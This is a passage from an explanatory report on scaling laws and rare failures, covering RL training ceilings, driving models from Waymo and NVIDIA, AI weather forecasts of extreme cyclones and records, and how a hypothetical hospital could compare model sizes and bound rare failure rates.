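Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how far such training can go when the model and the problems stay the same. They had about 53,000 mathematics problems, so using more compute meant making more passes over them. The share of held-out problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

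R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, C is compute, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve closely predicted the second half.

Many changes to the training method affected only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. The programs that generated solutions and those that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same problems and model size. Moving to a much larger model also raised the ceiling. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that a model is too small,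 because a flaw in the training method can also cause one.

This ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method, and doesn't show what more problems would achieve. The curve also can't represent overfitting, because R never falls as compute grows. Tan and colleagues' main formula has no ceiling, so its predicted error keeps shrinking towards zero as data increases. Their alternative, an S-shaped curve with a minimum error, is more plausible for long runs but has several parameters that their data can't determine.

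### What pretraining supplies

Every model in these experiments was pretrained on a large body of text before it saw any comparisons or mathematics problems. This is probably the main reason why models with billions of parameters did not overfit to so few examples. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information about preferences, so Gao and colleagues' 90,000 comparisons provided at most 90,000 bits, far too few to determine 3 billion parameters from scratch. A pretrained model already represents features such as relevance, tone and factual detail, so the comparisons mainly have to teach it which of them matter.

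Pretraining on cheap preference data can further reduce the need for expensive data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. They then trained the models on human comparisons collected for the purpose. Training on the forum data first helped most when there were few of these comparisons. With 7,000 comparisons, it raised some test scores by more than 10%.

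In the forum experiment, larger models were better at spotting answers with deliberately planted flaws. On questions with a definite answer, more data improved results on more of the tests as models grew. On tests of subjective preference, neither size nor data brought steady gains. The researchers suspect that some of those tests reward style, such as longer answers, while their models became more neutral about style with training.

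Parameter count alone does not capture these differences in prior knowledge. When Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3 models, the 70-billion-parameter model solved about 50% of the held-out problems, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved about 59%. The two families differ in design as well as training data, but size can hardly explain the gap. Even within one family, a larger pretrained model usually has more knowledge as well as more capacity, as was probably true of the pretrained image networks on Waterbirds.

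A large pretrained model is therefore not comparable with an equally large one trained from scratch on the task data. If the hypothetical hospital uses a model pretrained on medical literature, the model may recognise an unusual reaction because its training text included case reports of it. A model trained only on the 50,000 records would have almost no examples to learn from. But the pretrained model's advantage depends on whether its text covered that reaction, and further training on ordinary patients could weaken its ability to recognise it, as mathematics training weakened performance on logic puzzles. The hospital would need to retest the model on rare reactions after every round of training.

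## Models that predict and plan driving

A company with a fleet of cars can record hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, far more data than the hypothetical hospital has. But most of those hours show a car staying in its lane, so the manoeuvres that matter most for safety can still be scarce. Two studies from 2025, one by the robotaxi company Waymo and one by the chipmaker NVIDIA, measured how driving models improve with scale. In both, larger models predicted driving better when they had plenty of data. Their results differ on whether better prediction makes a car drive better.

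### Predicting eight road users at once

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers to train 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. Each model receives the last five seconds of everyone's movements, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users (drivers, cyclists or pedestrians).

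The method closely resembles language modelling. The model predicts in half-second steps, and at each step it assigns a probability to every movement in a fixed list for each road user. It predicts the eight road users' movements separately within a step, but takes all eight into account at the next step. For example, if it predicts that a pedestrian will step into the road, it can then predict that a car will start braking half a second later.

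The lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, C, followed a power law with a floor:

L = a × C^b + L∞

Here a, b and L∞ are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, and L∞ is the floor, like E in the formula for language models. Some of that floor probably comes from inherent unpredictability, but the researchers suspect that limited data also contributes. They cut their training examples from 30-second recordings in overlapping windows, so each example shares about 90% of its content with the next.

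The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.63, and the best number of training examples grew as C^0.44. A developer with ten times more compute would do best with a model about 4.3 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues describe this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as data, which is roughly the ratio of the two exponents. The error margins are wide enough that the two could grow at almost the same rate, as they do in language models.

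At equal compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and it trained on correspondingly more data. The researchers hypothesise that uncommon driving behaviour needs more data. Their recordings are mostly of uneventful driving, so a model has to process a great many examples to get enough unusual ones. They also suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language does, but they tested neither idea. Part of the gap may come from the setup, because only about a fifth of the tokens the driving models process are movements they have to predict, while a language model learns from every token.

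At equal compute, larger driving models train on fewer examples, so the small optimal model size does not mean that larger models overfit. Training on less data is also why Gopher performed worse than the smaller Chinchilla.

### Turns and lane changes

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's camera-based models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving to predict the car's own path for the next three seconds. They compared two image networks, ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and ResNet-50 with 24.3 million, and kept the rest of the model the same. The errors below are distances between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

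| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Hours within the full 8,192 | ResNet-18's error, full data | Total hours ResNet-50 needs to match it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 7,520 | 0.88 m | 2,970 |
| Turns | 5.2% | 426 | 1.73 m | 2,597 |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 246 | 1.54 m | 1,815 |

The larger network needed 64% to 78% less data to reach the same error, and the reduction was largest for lane changes, the rarest manoeuvre. So when data was plentiful overall, increasing the network's size did not worsen its performance on rare manoeuvres.

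Errors on turns and lane changes were still nearly twice those on lane keeping. As with worst-group error, the average over all driving, 0.91 metres for ResNet-18, does not show this gap. Some of the gap must be due to the difficulty of these manoeuvres rather than their scarcity in the data. When the researchers added side cameras, errors on turns and lane changes fell by 4–5%, while errors on lane keeping stayed the same.

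The smallest dataset, 16 hours, contains only about 50 minutes of turns and 29 minutes of lane changes. Naumann and colleagues claim an advantage for ResNet-50 only where data is plentiful. They plot the results for small datasets but draw no conclusion about model size. Comparing model sizes on those datasets would be hard to interpret because they used no weight decay and went through the smallest dataset 20 times. Weak regularisation and repeated data made large language models perform worse than they could have.

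Collecting more of the same data is a slow way to improve. The researchers estimate from ResNet-18's curve that lowering the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and lowering it by 5% would take 273,000. These estimates are probably too low, because an earlier version of the curve predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

Choosing which data to train on helps more. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues' *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) divides recordings into domains, fits a scaling law to each, and repeatedly adds data from the domain expected to raise the driving score most. This method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less data. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained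 specifically on all-way stops handled them far better than a general driving model with 34 billion. Size still helped, since models with 8 billion parameters generally beat those with 2 billion.

Many examples of a manoeuvre are not enough if they are all alike. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that learned from nearly identical lane changes. The planner steered around an obstacle at a moderate distance, but when the researchers moved the car closer, it did not steer more sharply and its planned path hit the obstacle.

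Recordings also show how other road users drive. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that ten miles of this driving are as useful as two to three miles of their own drivers' driving. The same vehicles recorded both, so data from other sources may be less useful than this estimate suggests.

### Larger models and a richer training signal

Results from other driving studies are mixed on whether larger models help when data is limited. In *STELLAR* (2026), a study of 3D perception, larger models had lower loss at every dataset size, and the gain was steepest on the smallest dataset, which still had 3.2 million examples. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), doubling the parameters of an already large motion model improved training accuracy by only 2%, and the model showed signs of overfitting on the largest dataset available.

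In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a model with half a billion parameters overfitted when trained on 100,000 video segments. Stopping training early cut its error from 1.11 to 1.02 metres, about 40% of the improvement from using 20 times as many segments. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) compares models built on vision-language networks of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, but does not draw a scaling law from them because about 2,000 training sequences may be too few for the larger models.

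In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared planners with 50 million and 7 billion parameters on the same three amounts of data. Average error is the mean distance from the human driver's path over three seconds.

| Training frames | Average error, 50 million parameters | Average error, 7 billion parameters | Larger planner's collision rate, relative to the smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
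| 70,000 | 2.59 m | 2.58 m | 6% lower |
| 700,000 | 1.75 m | 2.14 m | 26% higher |
| 70 million | 1.26 m | 1.22 m | 14% higher |

With 70 million frames, the larger planner predicted the driver's path slightly better but collided more. A developer who looked only at prediction error would have picked it. However, the planners differ in the kind of image network they use as well as in size. The test set also has only 100 scenarios, so the gap in collisions could be chance.

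Li and colleagues blame a shortage of training signal rather than size itself. A recorded path consists of a few coordinates, which is very little information for adjusting billions of parameters. They therefore also trained some models to predict camera images, so that each example contained thousands of details to predict. With 70 million frames, this reduced collisions by 20% in an 8-billion-parameter design and by 16% in a 7-billion-parameter design. With 700,000 frames, the results were mixed, and collisions rose by 11% in the 7-billion-parameter design.

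A transfer experiment supports their explanation. Li and colleagues trained planners first on a large collection of ordinary driving, then on a smaller set of difficult situations. The extra data raised the 50-million-parameter planner's driving score from 79.2 to 83.6 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter planner's from 77.9 to 71.6. The 8-billion-parameter design's score also fell, from 68.7 to 62.2, when it learned only from recorded paths, but rose from 80.7 to 85.6 when it also learned to predict images. The researchers think the large models had overfitted to the manoeuvres in the first collection.

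Images seem to contain enough information for a large model to use. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that the loss of a video-prediction model kept falling as the model grew from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, though this loss does not directly measure how well such a model would drive.

### When the model has to live with its mistakes

All the errors reported so far come from open-loop tests, which compare a predicted path with the one a human driver took. The model's mistakes don't affect the next image, because it comes from a recording of the human's drive. In a closed-loop test, the model's predictions control the car. If the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the next image shows the road from a position that human drivers rarely occupy. The training data contains few images from such positions, so the model's next prediction may be worse, and the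 car may drift further.

Open-loop tests can also reward a planner for assuming that the car will carry on as before, which predicts a recording well but is a bad way to drive. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a planner that lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop performance when it received extra information about the car's own motion.

Waymo and NVIDIA both put their models through closed-loop tests in simulation. Their setups had little in common.

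| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model receives | Positions of road users, map, traffic lights, five seconds of history | Current camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, the next manoeuvre |
| How it chooses a path | Samples 128 plans and picks one close to the rest, with an adjustment for progress | Predicts one path |
| Test | 30-second scenarios with recorded and simulated traffic | Two motorway scenarios with very little traffic |
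| Failure | Causing a collision, or making much more or less progress than the human driver | Leaving the drivable area |
| Result | Failures fell steadily with training compute | Distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of data |

In simulation, NVIDIA's cars averaged about one kilometre between failures, or roughly half a minute at motorway speed. Training on 8,192 hours of driving instead of 256 made no clear difference to that distance, although open-loop error, which is measured against recorded driving, kept falling. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator's did not help, and neither did widening the planning part of the network.

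Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no link between prediction and driving because they compared models with different designs and training objectives, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. That can't fully explain NVIDIA's result, because Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while they added data. The simulator is a more likely cause. NVIDIA's models learned from real images but were tested on rendered ones, while Waymo's received positions, which look the same in simulation as in reality. Waymo's method also discards unusual plans and chooses again ten times a second. NVIDIA's test had only two motorway scenarios, so a single difficult stretch of road might stop every model at about the same distance.

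Waymo's result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the larger models also trained on more data. The tests were also all in simulation, although Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* presents the result as a sign that more data and compute can improve driving on real roads.

Some open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving much better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for planners of different designs. Distance from the human path barely predicted the closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would be perfect, but the scores they list give only about −0.14. A composite score covering collisions, staying on the road and progress predicted the closed-loop score much better, with a correlation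 of 0.90 across eight planners.

The collision part of that composite had a correlation of only 0.45. The planner with the best open-loop collision score came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, although they also say that the scoring rules for this comparison count slow driving separately. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends reporting results from both recorded driving and a simulator with reactive traffic.

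### Noticing the other car too late

Researchers can also examine what information a planner's network holds before a crash. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small planners, with 1.2 to 1.4 million parameters, on up to 80,000 recorded scenes. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the planners' internal activity where each nearby vehicle would be in one to four seconds.

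Planners that imitated human drivers hit another vehicle in 18.3% of test scenes after training on 100 scenes and in 7.3% after training on 10,000, but training on 80,000 did not lower the rate further. The probes improved mainly on easy cases, such as vehicles going straight, and stayed weak on turns and reversing. Information about the vehicle that the car was going to hit became prominent only in the last second before the collision, which is usually too late to avoid it.

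The planners also relied on other traffic in ways that make no sense. When the researchers removed every other vehicle from a scene, the planners left the road more often, even though this should have made the task easier.

When Jeon and colleagues altered a network's internal representation of another vehicle, the plan decoded from the network often changed too, in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation planner. Correcting a wrong prediction often made the decoded plan safer. They didn't measure whether these changes prevented crashes, but the results suggest that better predictions of other vehicles would help if they came early enough. The planners were all about the same size, so the study doesn't show whether a larger one would detect danger sooner.

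The training method made a bigger difference than extra recordings. A planner trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 scenes in a simulator hit another vehicle in only 2.3% of test scenes. It also detected the other vehicle late, but got into such situations much less often. "DriveMLP" similarly reports that a lightweight planner trained in closed loop needed less data and better withstood random disturbances to its actions than leading planners trained only on recordings.

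### Fitting the model into the car

A driving model must run on the car's computer and react within a fraction of a second. In tests for *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), two planners with about 8 billion parameters took nearly 0.6 seconds per frame on a data-centre chip. A car at 100 km/h travels 16 metres in that time. Li and colleagues cut the delay of their own model from 118 to 74 milliseconds by adding a smaller, 500-million-parameter network to choose actions.

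The small size of Waymo's optimal models is an advantage because a developer can use more compute for training without making the model too slow for the car. A small model can also produce more samples. Baniodeh and colleagues found that sampling many possible futures from a small model and grouping them made it competitive with a larger one up to a point, after which running the larger model was the better use of compute.

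Waymo has also used distillation to give a small model the benefits of an ensemble. In *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation*, Ettinger, Goel and colleagues (2024) started with a model they had tuned on about 570 hours of driving to be as accurate as possible without overfitting. They argue that enlarging it without more data would risk overfitting, so they trained 20 copies from different random starting points.

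They pooled all the copies' predicted paths and grouped similar ones rather than averaging them. If one copy lists a left turn first and another lists going straight first, the average is a path that no driver would take. They then trained a small model to give high probability to both the pooled paths and the path the road user actually took. They raised the weight of unlikely paths so that the small model would still predict them.

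| Model | Compute needed to run it | Precision averaged over manoeuvres (higher is better) | Predictions that overlap another road user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 1 | 0.412 | 0.127 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 20 | 0.446 | 0.124 |
| Distilled model | 1.36 | 0.438 | 0.127 |

The precision measure gives a U-turn as much weight as driving straight, so it reflects rare manoeuvres better than an ordinary average. The distilled model kept about three-quarters of the ensemble's gain in precision while using about a fifteenth of the compute. It kept none of the ensemble's small reduction in overlaps, the measure closest to a collision. Ettinger and colleagues did not train a single model 20 times larger, so their results support distillation but do not prove that a larger model would have been worse.

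### Collisions without their severity

None of these studies counts serious crashes separately. Waymo's measure counts a collision as one failure, the same as driving much more slowly than a human would. The total could therefore fall while collisions rose, if slow-driving failures fell by more. NVIDIA's tests included almost no traffic, and Naumann and colleagues left unusual and dangerous situations out of their analysis because finding them would have required separate definitions and labels.

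Some combined scores weight failures in ways few passengers would accept. Under one version of the closed-loop rules that Wang and colleagues describe, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.50, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two penalties for slowness therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

Separate safety figures are more useful. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters had the lowest rates of close encounters (19.1%), at-fault incidents (5.4%) and leaving the road (9.8%) among the methods compared, but made somewhat less progress along the route. The NeuroNCAP test comes closest to measuring severity, because it simulates impending crashes and gives partial credit for hitting something at a lower speed. In *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), increasing the model's size from 3 billion to 7 billion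 parameters improved prediction error by 30.4% but the NeuroNCAP score by only 9.3%, to 2.25 out of 5. That score is an average over many simulated crashes, so it can't show whether the worst crashes became rarer with the larger model. Counting such crashes on real roads would require driving an enormous distance.

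## Weather models and storms missing from the record

Weather forecasters have only one atmosphere to observe, so they must wait for rare events to occur, whereas a driving company can send out more cars to find examples of a rare manoeuvre. The detailed global record covers a few decades, and the most dangerous events are the rarest. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, note that tropical cyclones fill only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, and most of those cyclones are not especially strong.

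Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes it by running a physics-based model over past decades and continually correcting the model with observations, so ERA5 also covers places where nobody was measuring. An AI model learns to predict the next snapshot, usually six hours ahead, from the current one. For a longer forecast, it uses its own prediction as the next input.

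Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, used snapshots that each record 71 quantities at about a million points, or some 74 million numbers. These models therefore don't have the shortage of training signal that Li and colleagues blamed for the poor results of large driving models, but they do lack examples of distinct weather. ERA5 has about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022, but two snapshots an hour apart are nearly identical, and a cyclone that lasts a week appears in 168 of them.

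### Larger models or longer training

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five well-known designs at many sizes on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 and measured their average squared error on 2021. For each design, the loss followed

L = α/D^β

where D is the number of training samples the model has processed, and α and β are fitted constants. A larger β means that the model gains more from further training.

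| Model | Parameters in its usual form | β | Loss after ten times more training samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | 0.51 | 31% of the original |
| AIFS | 255 million | 0.46 | 35% |
| Pangu-Weather | 276 million | 0.43 | 37% |
| GraphCast | 37 million | 0.36 | 44% |
| SFNO | 433 million | 0.34 | 46% |

Loss also fell as a power law in model size in all five designs. Pangu-Weather gained little from extra parameters at first, but gained more when Yu and colleagues doubled the number of training samples. For a fixed compute budget, they recommend training smaller models for longer and using wide networks rather than deep ones.

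As with Chinchilla, this is advice about dividing a compute budget, and it doesn't mean that smaller models generalise better. D counts every sample processed, including repeats, so increasing it lengthens training without extending the weather record. Subramanian and colleagues describe these runs as less than one epoch long, so they are a poor guide to what happens once a model has seen the whole record.

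Subramanian and colleagues did reach that point. They trained one simple design at sizes from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, often for several epochs and with up to about 60 times as much compute as Yu and colleagues used. Their best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.58, and the best number of samples as C^0.43. With ten times as much compute, the best model would be 3.8 times as large and train on 2.7 times as many samples. This favours size more than Yu and colleagues' advice does, but the two studies used different designs and compute budgets, so it is hard to say which is the better guide.

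Subramanian and colleagues then used their formula to predict the loss of two larger models, one with 385 million parameters trained for about 6 epochs and one with 1.24 billion trained for about 14. Both models' training loss came close to the predicted values, but their loss on unseen weather was higher than predicted and levelled off at around 0.005, which suggests overfitting.

Stronger regularisation narrowed the gap between the largest model's losses on training and unseen weather, but the loss on unseen weather levelled off slightly higher, near 0.006. That seems to conflict with the language-model experiments, where tuning weight decay made larger models better again. However, Subramanian and colleagues tried only one stronger setting, a weight decay of 0.1, and stopped that run early. Kim and colleagues found that value far too weak for their language models. The best value may be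 quite different for weather, so better tuning could still help.

Average error is also an incomplete measure of a forecast. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, tested the same family of models on forecasts of up to ten days. The scaling law could appear to hold for all weather variables combined even when it failed for many individual variables at long range.

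In forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis (2019) made three and five days ahead, Subramanian and colleagues' larger models produced a plausible cyclone, while their smaller models produced blocky, unrealistic patterns. Two of the smaller models had stopped training too soon, and the patterns disappeared with more training. The training data for all the models also included many strong cyclones, so the example doesn't test how well they forecast a kind of storm that is missing from the record.

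### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To simulate one, the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and then used it to forecast real strong cyclones.

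The lower the air pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues deleted every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in ERA5. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. Two more sets each lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin.

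The researchers trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set, starting each copy from different random values. They tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which roughly corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5.

| Strong cyclones missing from training | Share of all snapshots deleted | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
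| None (random deletion) | 25% | About the same |
| All | 25% | Intensification stalls near 980 hPa |
| Western Pacific only | About 13% | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| North Atlantic only | About 2% | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) with each version of the model, using five copies of each and 51 slightly different starting conditions. With strong cyclones in the training data, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts. Without them, the storm weakened at first in every forecast, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started forecasts from storms stronger than any in training, the model weakened them towards the range in its training data.

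An ensemble would not have helped here, because the five copies had the same gap in their training data and made the same mistake. Their agreement could even have reassured a forecaster. Standard scores did not reveal the problem either, because the version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones.

The training data still included low pressures, because Sun and colleagues left in storms outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. The two kinds of storm also have different wind patterns around the centre. The model apparently learned little about tropical cyclones from the other storms.

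Strong cyclones in another ocean were much more useful to the model than weak ones. When only the Western Pacific storms were missing from its training data, it did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there, and worse on the rest. Sun and colleagues suggest it did worse because it had fewer strong storms to learn from, since about half of them occur in the Western Pacific. The model could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones to a new place, but it could not use weak cyclones to work out how strong ones behave.

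Every version had the same architecture and the same number of parameters. The random deletion also rules out the dataset's smaller size as the cause. The experiment isolates the effect of whether the training data covered the relevant events, and it provides no evidence on whether a smaller or larger model would have done better. Testing that would mean repeating the whole experiment at several model sizes. This is possible but would take a lot of computing, since each of the 25 models took about a week on four processors.

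Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly, but the team tested only FourCastNet and only on cyclones. Heatwaves, for example, might be easier than cyclones to learn from milder cases.

### Later tests on broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real extremes instead of deleting data. They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in that calendar month in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast, HRES, on ordinary weather. On records, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew as the margin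 over the old record increased.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that this pattern doesn't prove that the models can't extrapolate. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and training on squared error teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The best single forecast is the average, 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 42 °C and breaks the record, that forecast is 2 °C too low, even though it is based on the exact odds.

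The results also depend on the reference data used to measure errors. Zhang and colleagues mainly judged the AI models against ERA5, but judged HRES against its own starting conditions. When Van Velthoven and colleagues judged all the models against ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records, but HRES did best when its starting conditions were the reference for all of them. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so that part of the original finding depends less on the choice of reference.

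A fairer test uses AI models that produce many possible forecasts to give each outcome a probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI models' errors were 18–34% lower for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the AI models did better than the ensemble two days ahead and one did much worse. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found an AI advantage for heat in every region, and weather-station measurements confirmed it.

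For safety, it matters where the improvement comes from. About 99% of one model's gain in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record fell. It raised fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record did fall. But on the most extreme cold records, the same model roughly halved the error. There were only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, some of them probably from the same heatwave, which is too few to draw firm conclusions.

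These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. Forecasting it may be more like forecasting a Pacific cyclone after training on Atlantic ones than like forecasting a strong cyclone after training only on weak ones. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions.

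Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, one of the newest AI models, predicted cyclone locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to make the peak winds too weak. ERA5 itself understates the peak winds of cyclones, so a larger model that fitted ERA5 more closely would presumably learn that error too.

### Adding simulated storms

Developers can give rare storms more weight in training, but that works only for storms the record contains. For the others, Sun and colleagues favour physics-based simulation. Its equations still apply to storms stronger than any on record, so it can produce examples that the record lacks. The difficulty is placing such a storm in a realistic global snapshot without teaching the AI model something false about the surrounding weather. Sun and colleagues are more doubtful about generating storms with AI because, when they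 wrote, nobody had shown that generative models could produce realistic extremes beyond their training data.

The strongest storms are rare in simulations too, so waiting for them to appear takes a lot of compute. Rare-event sampling needs less compute because it runs many simulations at once, drops those that seem unlikely to produce an extreme, and makes slightly altered copies of those that seem to be heading towards one. A fast AI model can help to judge which simulations to drop and which to copy. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI model with a physics-based climate model in this way.

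Another method starts from a real storm. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would make it resemble Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They list producing training data as one possible use.

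Hybrid models, which combine learned parts with physical equations, are another option. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists them among the remedies in its press release on Zhang and colleagues' study, along with simulated extremes and training methods from the statistics of extreme values. Sun and colleagues caution against assuming that added physics will be enough. In a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure differences around the centre nearly balance. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. Yet only the version trained without them failed to forecast Category 5 storms. Enforcing this balance might therefore make the model's storms more realistic without making them strong enough.

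Sun and colleagues' design could also test the value of simulated storms. Researchers could add them to the training set that lacks strong cyclones and see whether forecasts of the 20 real storms recover. Repeating this with models of several sizes could show whether a larger model makes better use of the simulated storms or just learns the simulator's mistakes more thoroughly.

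## Evidence needed before deploying a larger model

If the hypothetical hospital trains the model that is ten times larger, it has to decide whether to use it on the wards. Most of the experiments on text, games and images would not settle that decision, because they changed something besides size or kept a setting fixed that should have changed with size. The hospital can avoid both problems with careful design, but finding enough test cases to detect rare failures is harder.

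### A fair comparison of sizes

The engineers could train models of four sizes, each on four amounts of data, from an eighth of the records to all of them. Including the smaller amounts would show how the gap between large and small models changes with more data. If the large model does worse than a smaller one on an eighth of the records, equally well on half and slightly better on all of them, more records would probably increase its advantage.

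Developers should tune the regularisation, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs separately for each of the 16 combinations of model size and data amount. A fixed weight decay was enough to make a larger language model look worse than a smaller one. They should then train the best version of each combination five times from different random starting values, to see how much of any gap is due to chance. Eight tuning runs and five repeats per combination make 208 training runs. This is feasible with 50,000 records, but a developer whose model takes weeks to train may only be able to test two sizes and two amounts of data.

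The hospital should tune for worst-group error or for a score weighted by harm, because average error can hide worse results for rare groups, as it did on Waterbirds. It should also try averaging the outputs of a few small models, since such ensembles have beaten single larger models on text and Atari games. If one model is pretrained on medical text, the other should be too, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in pretraining data.

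The final test cases should come from other hospitals or later years. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly expects the test set for safety-related uses to share no data points with the training or validation data. It also says that a developer who changes the training after seeing the test results may need a new test set. EASA wants developers to analyse how much the outcome varies with the random starting values and changes to the training data.

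The engineers then count failures by severity, having agreed beforehand how much each kind matters. These are invented results for 100,000 patients:

| Failure | Harm per case | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needless alarm | 1 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Late warning, patient recovers | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Missed warning, patient dies | 10,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Total failures | | 4,202 | 3,153 |
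| Total harm | | 34,000 | 40,500 |

The large model fails a quarter less often but does 19% more harm. The increase in harm depends on a single extra death, which could easily be due to chance.

### How many tests it takes

If a model fails in a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is

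p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 474,000 cases, and if two occur, about 630,000.

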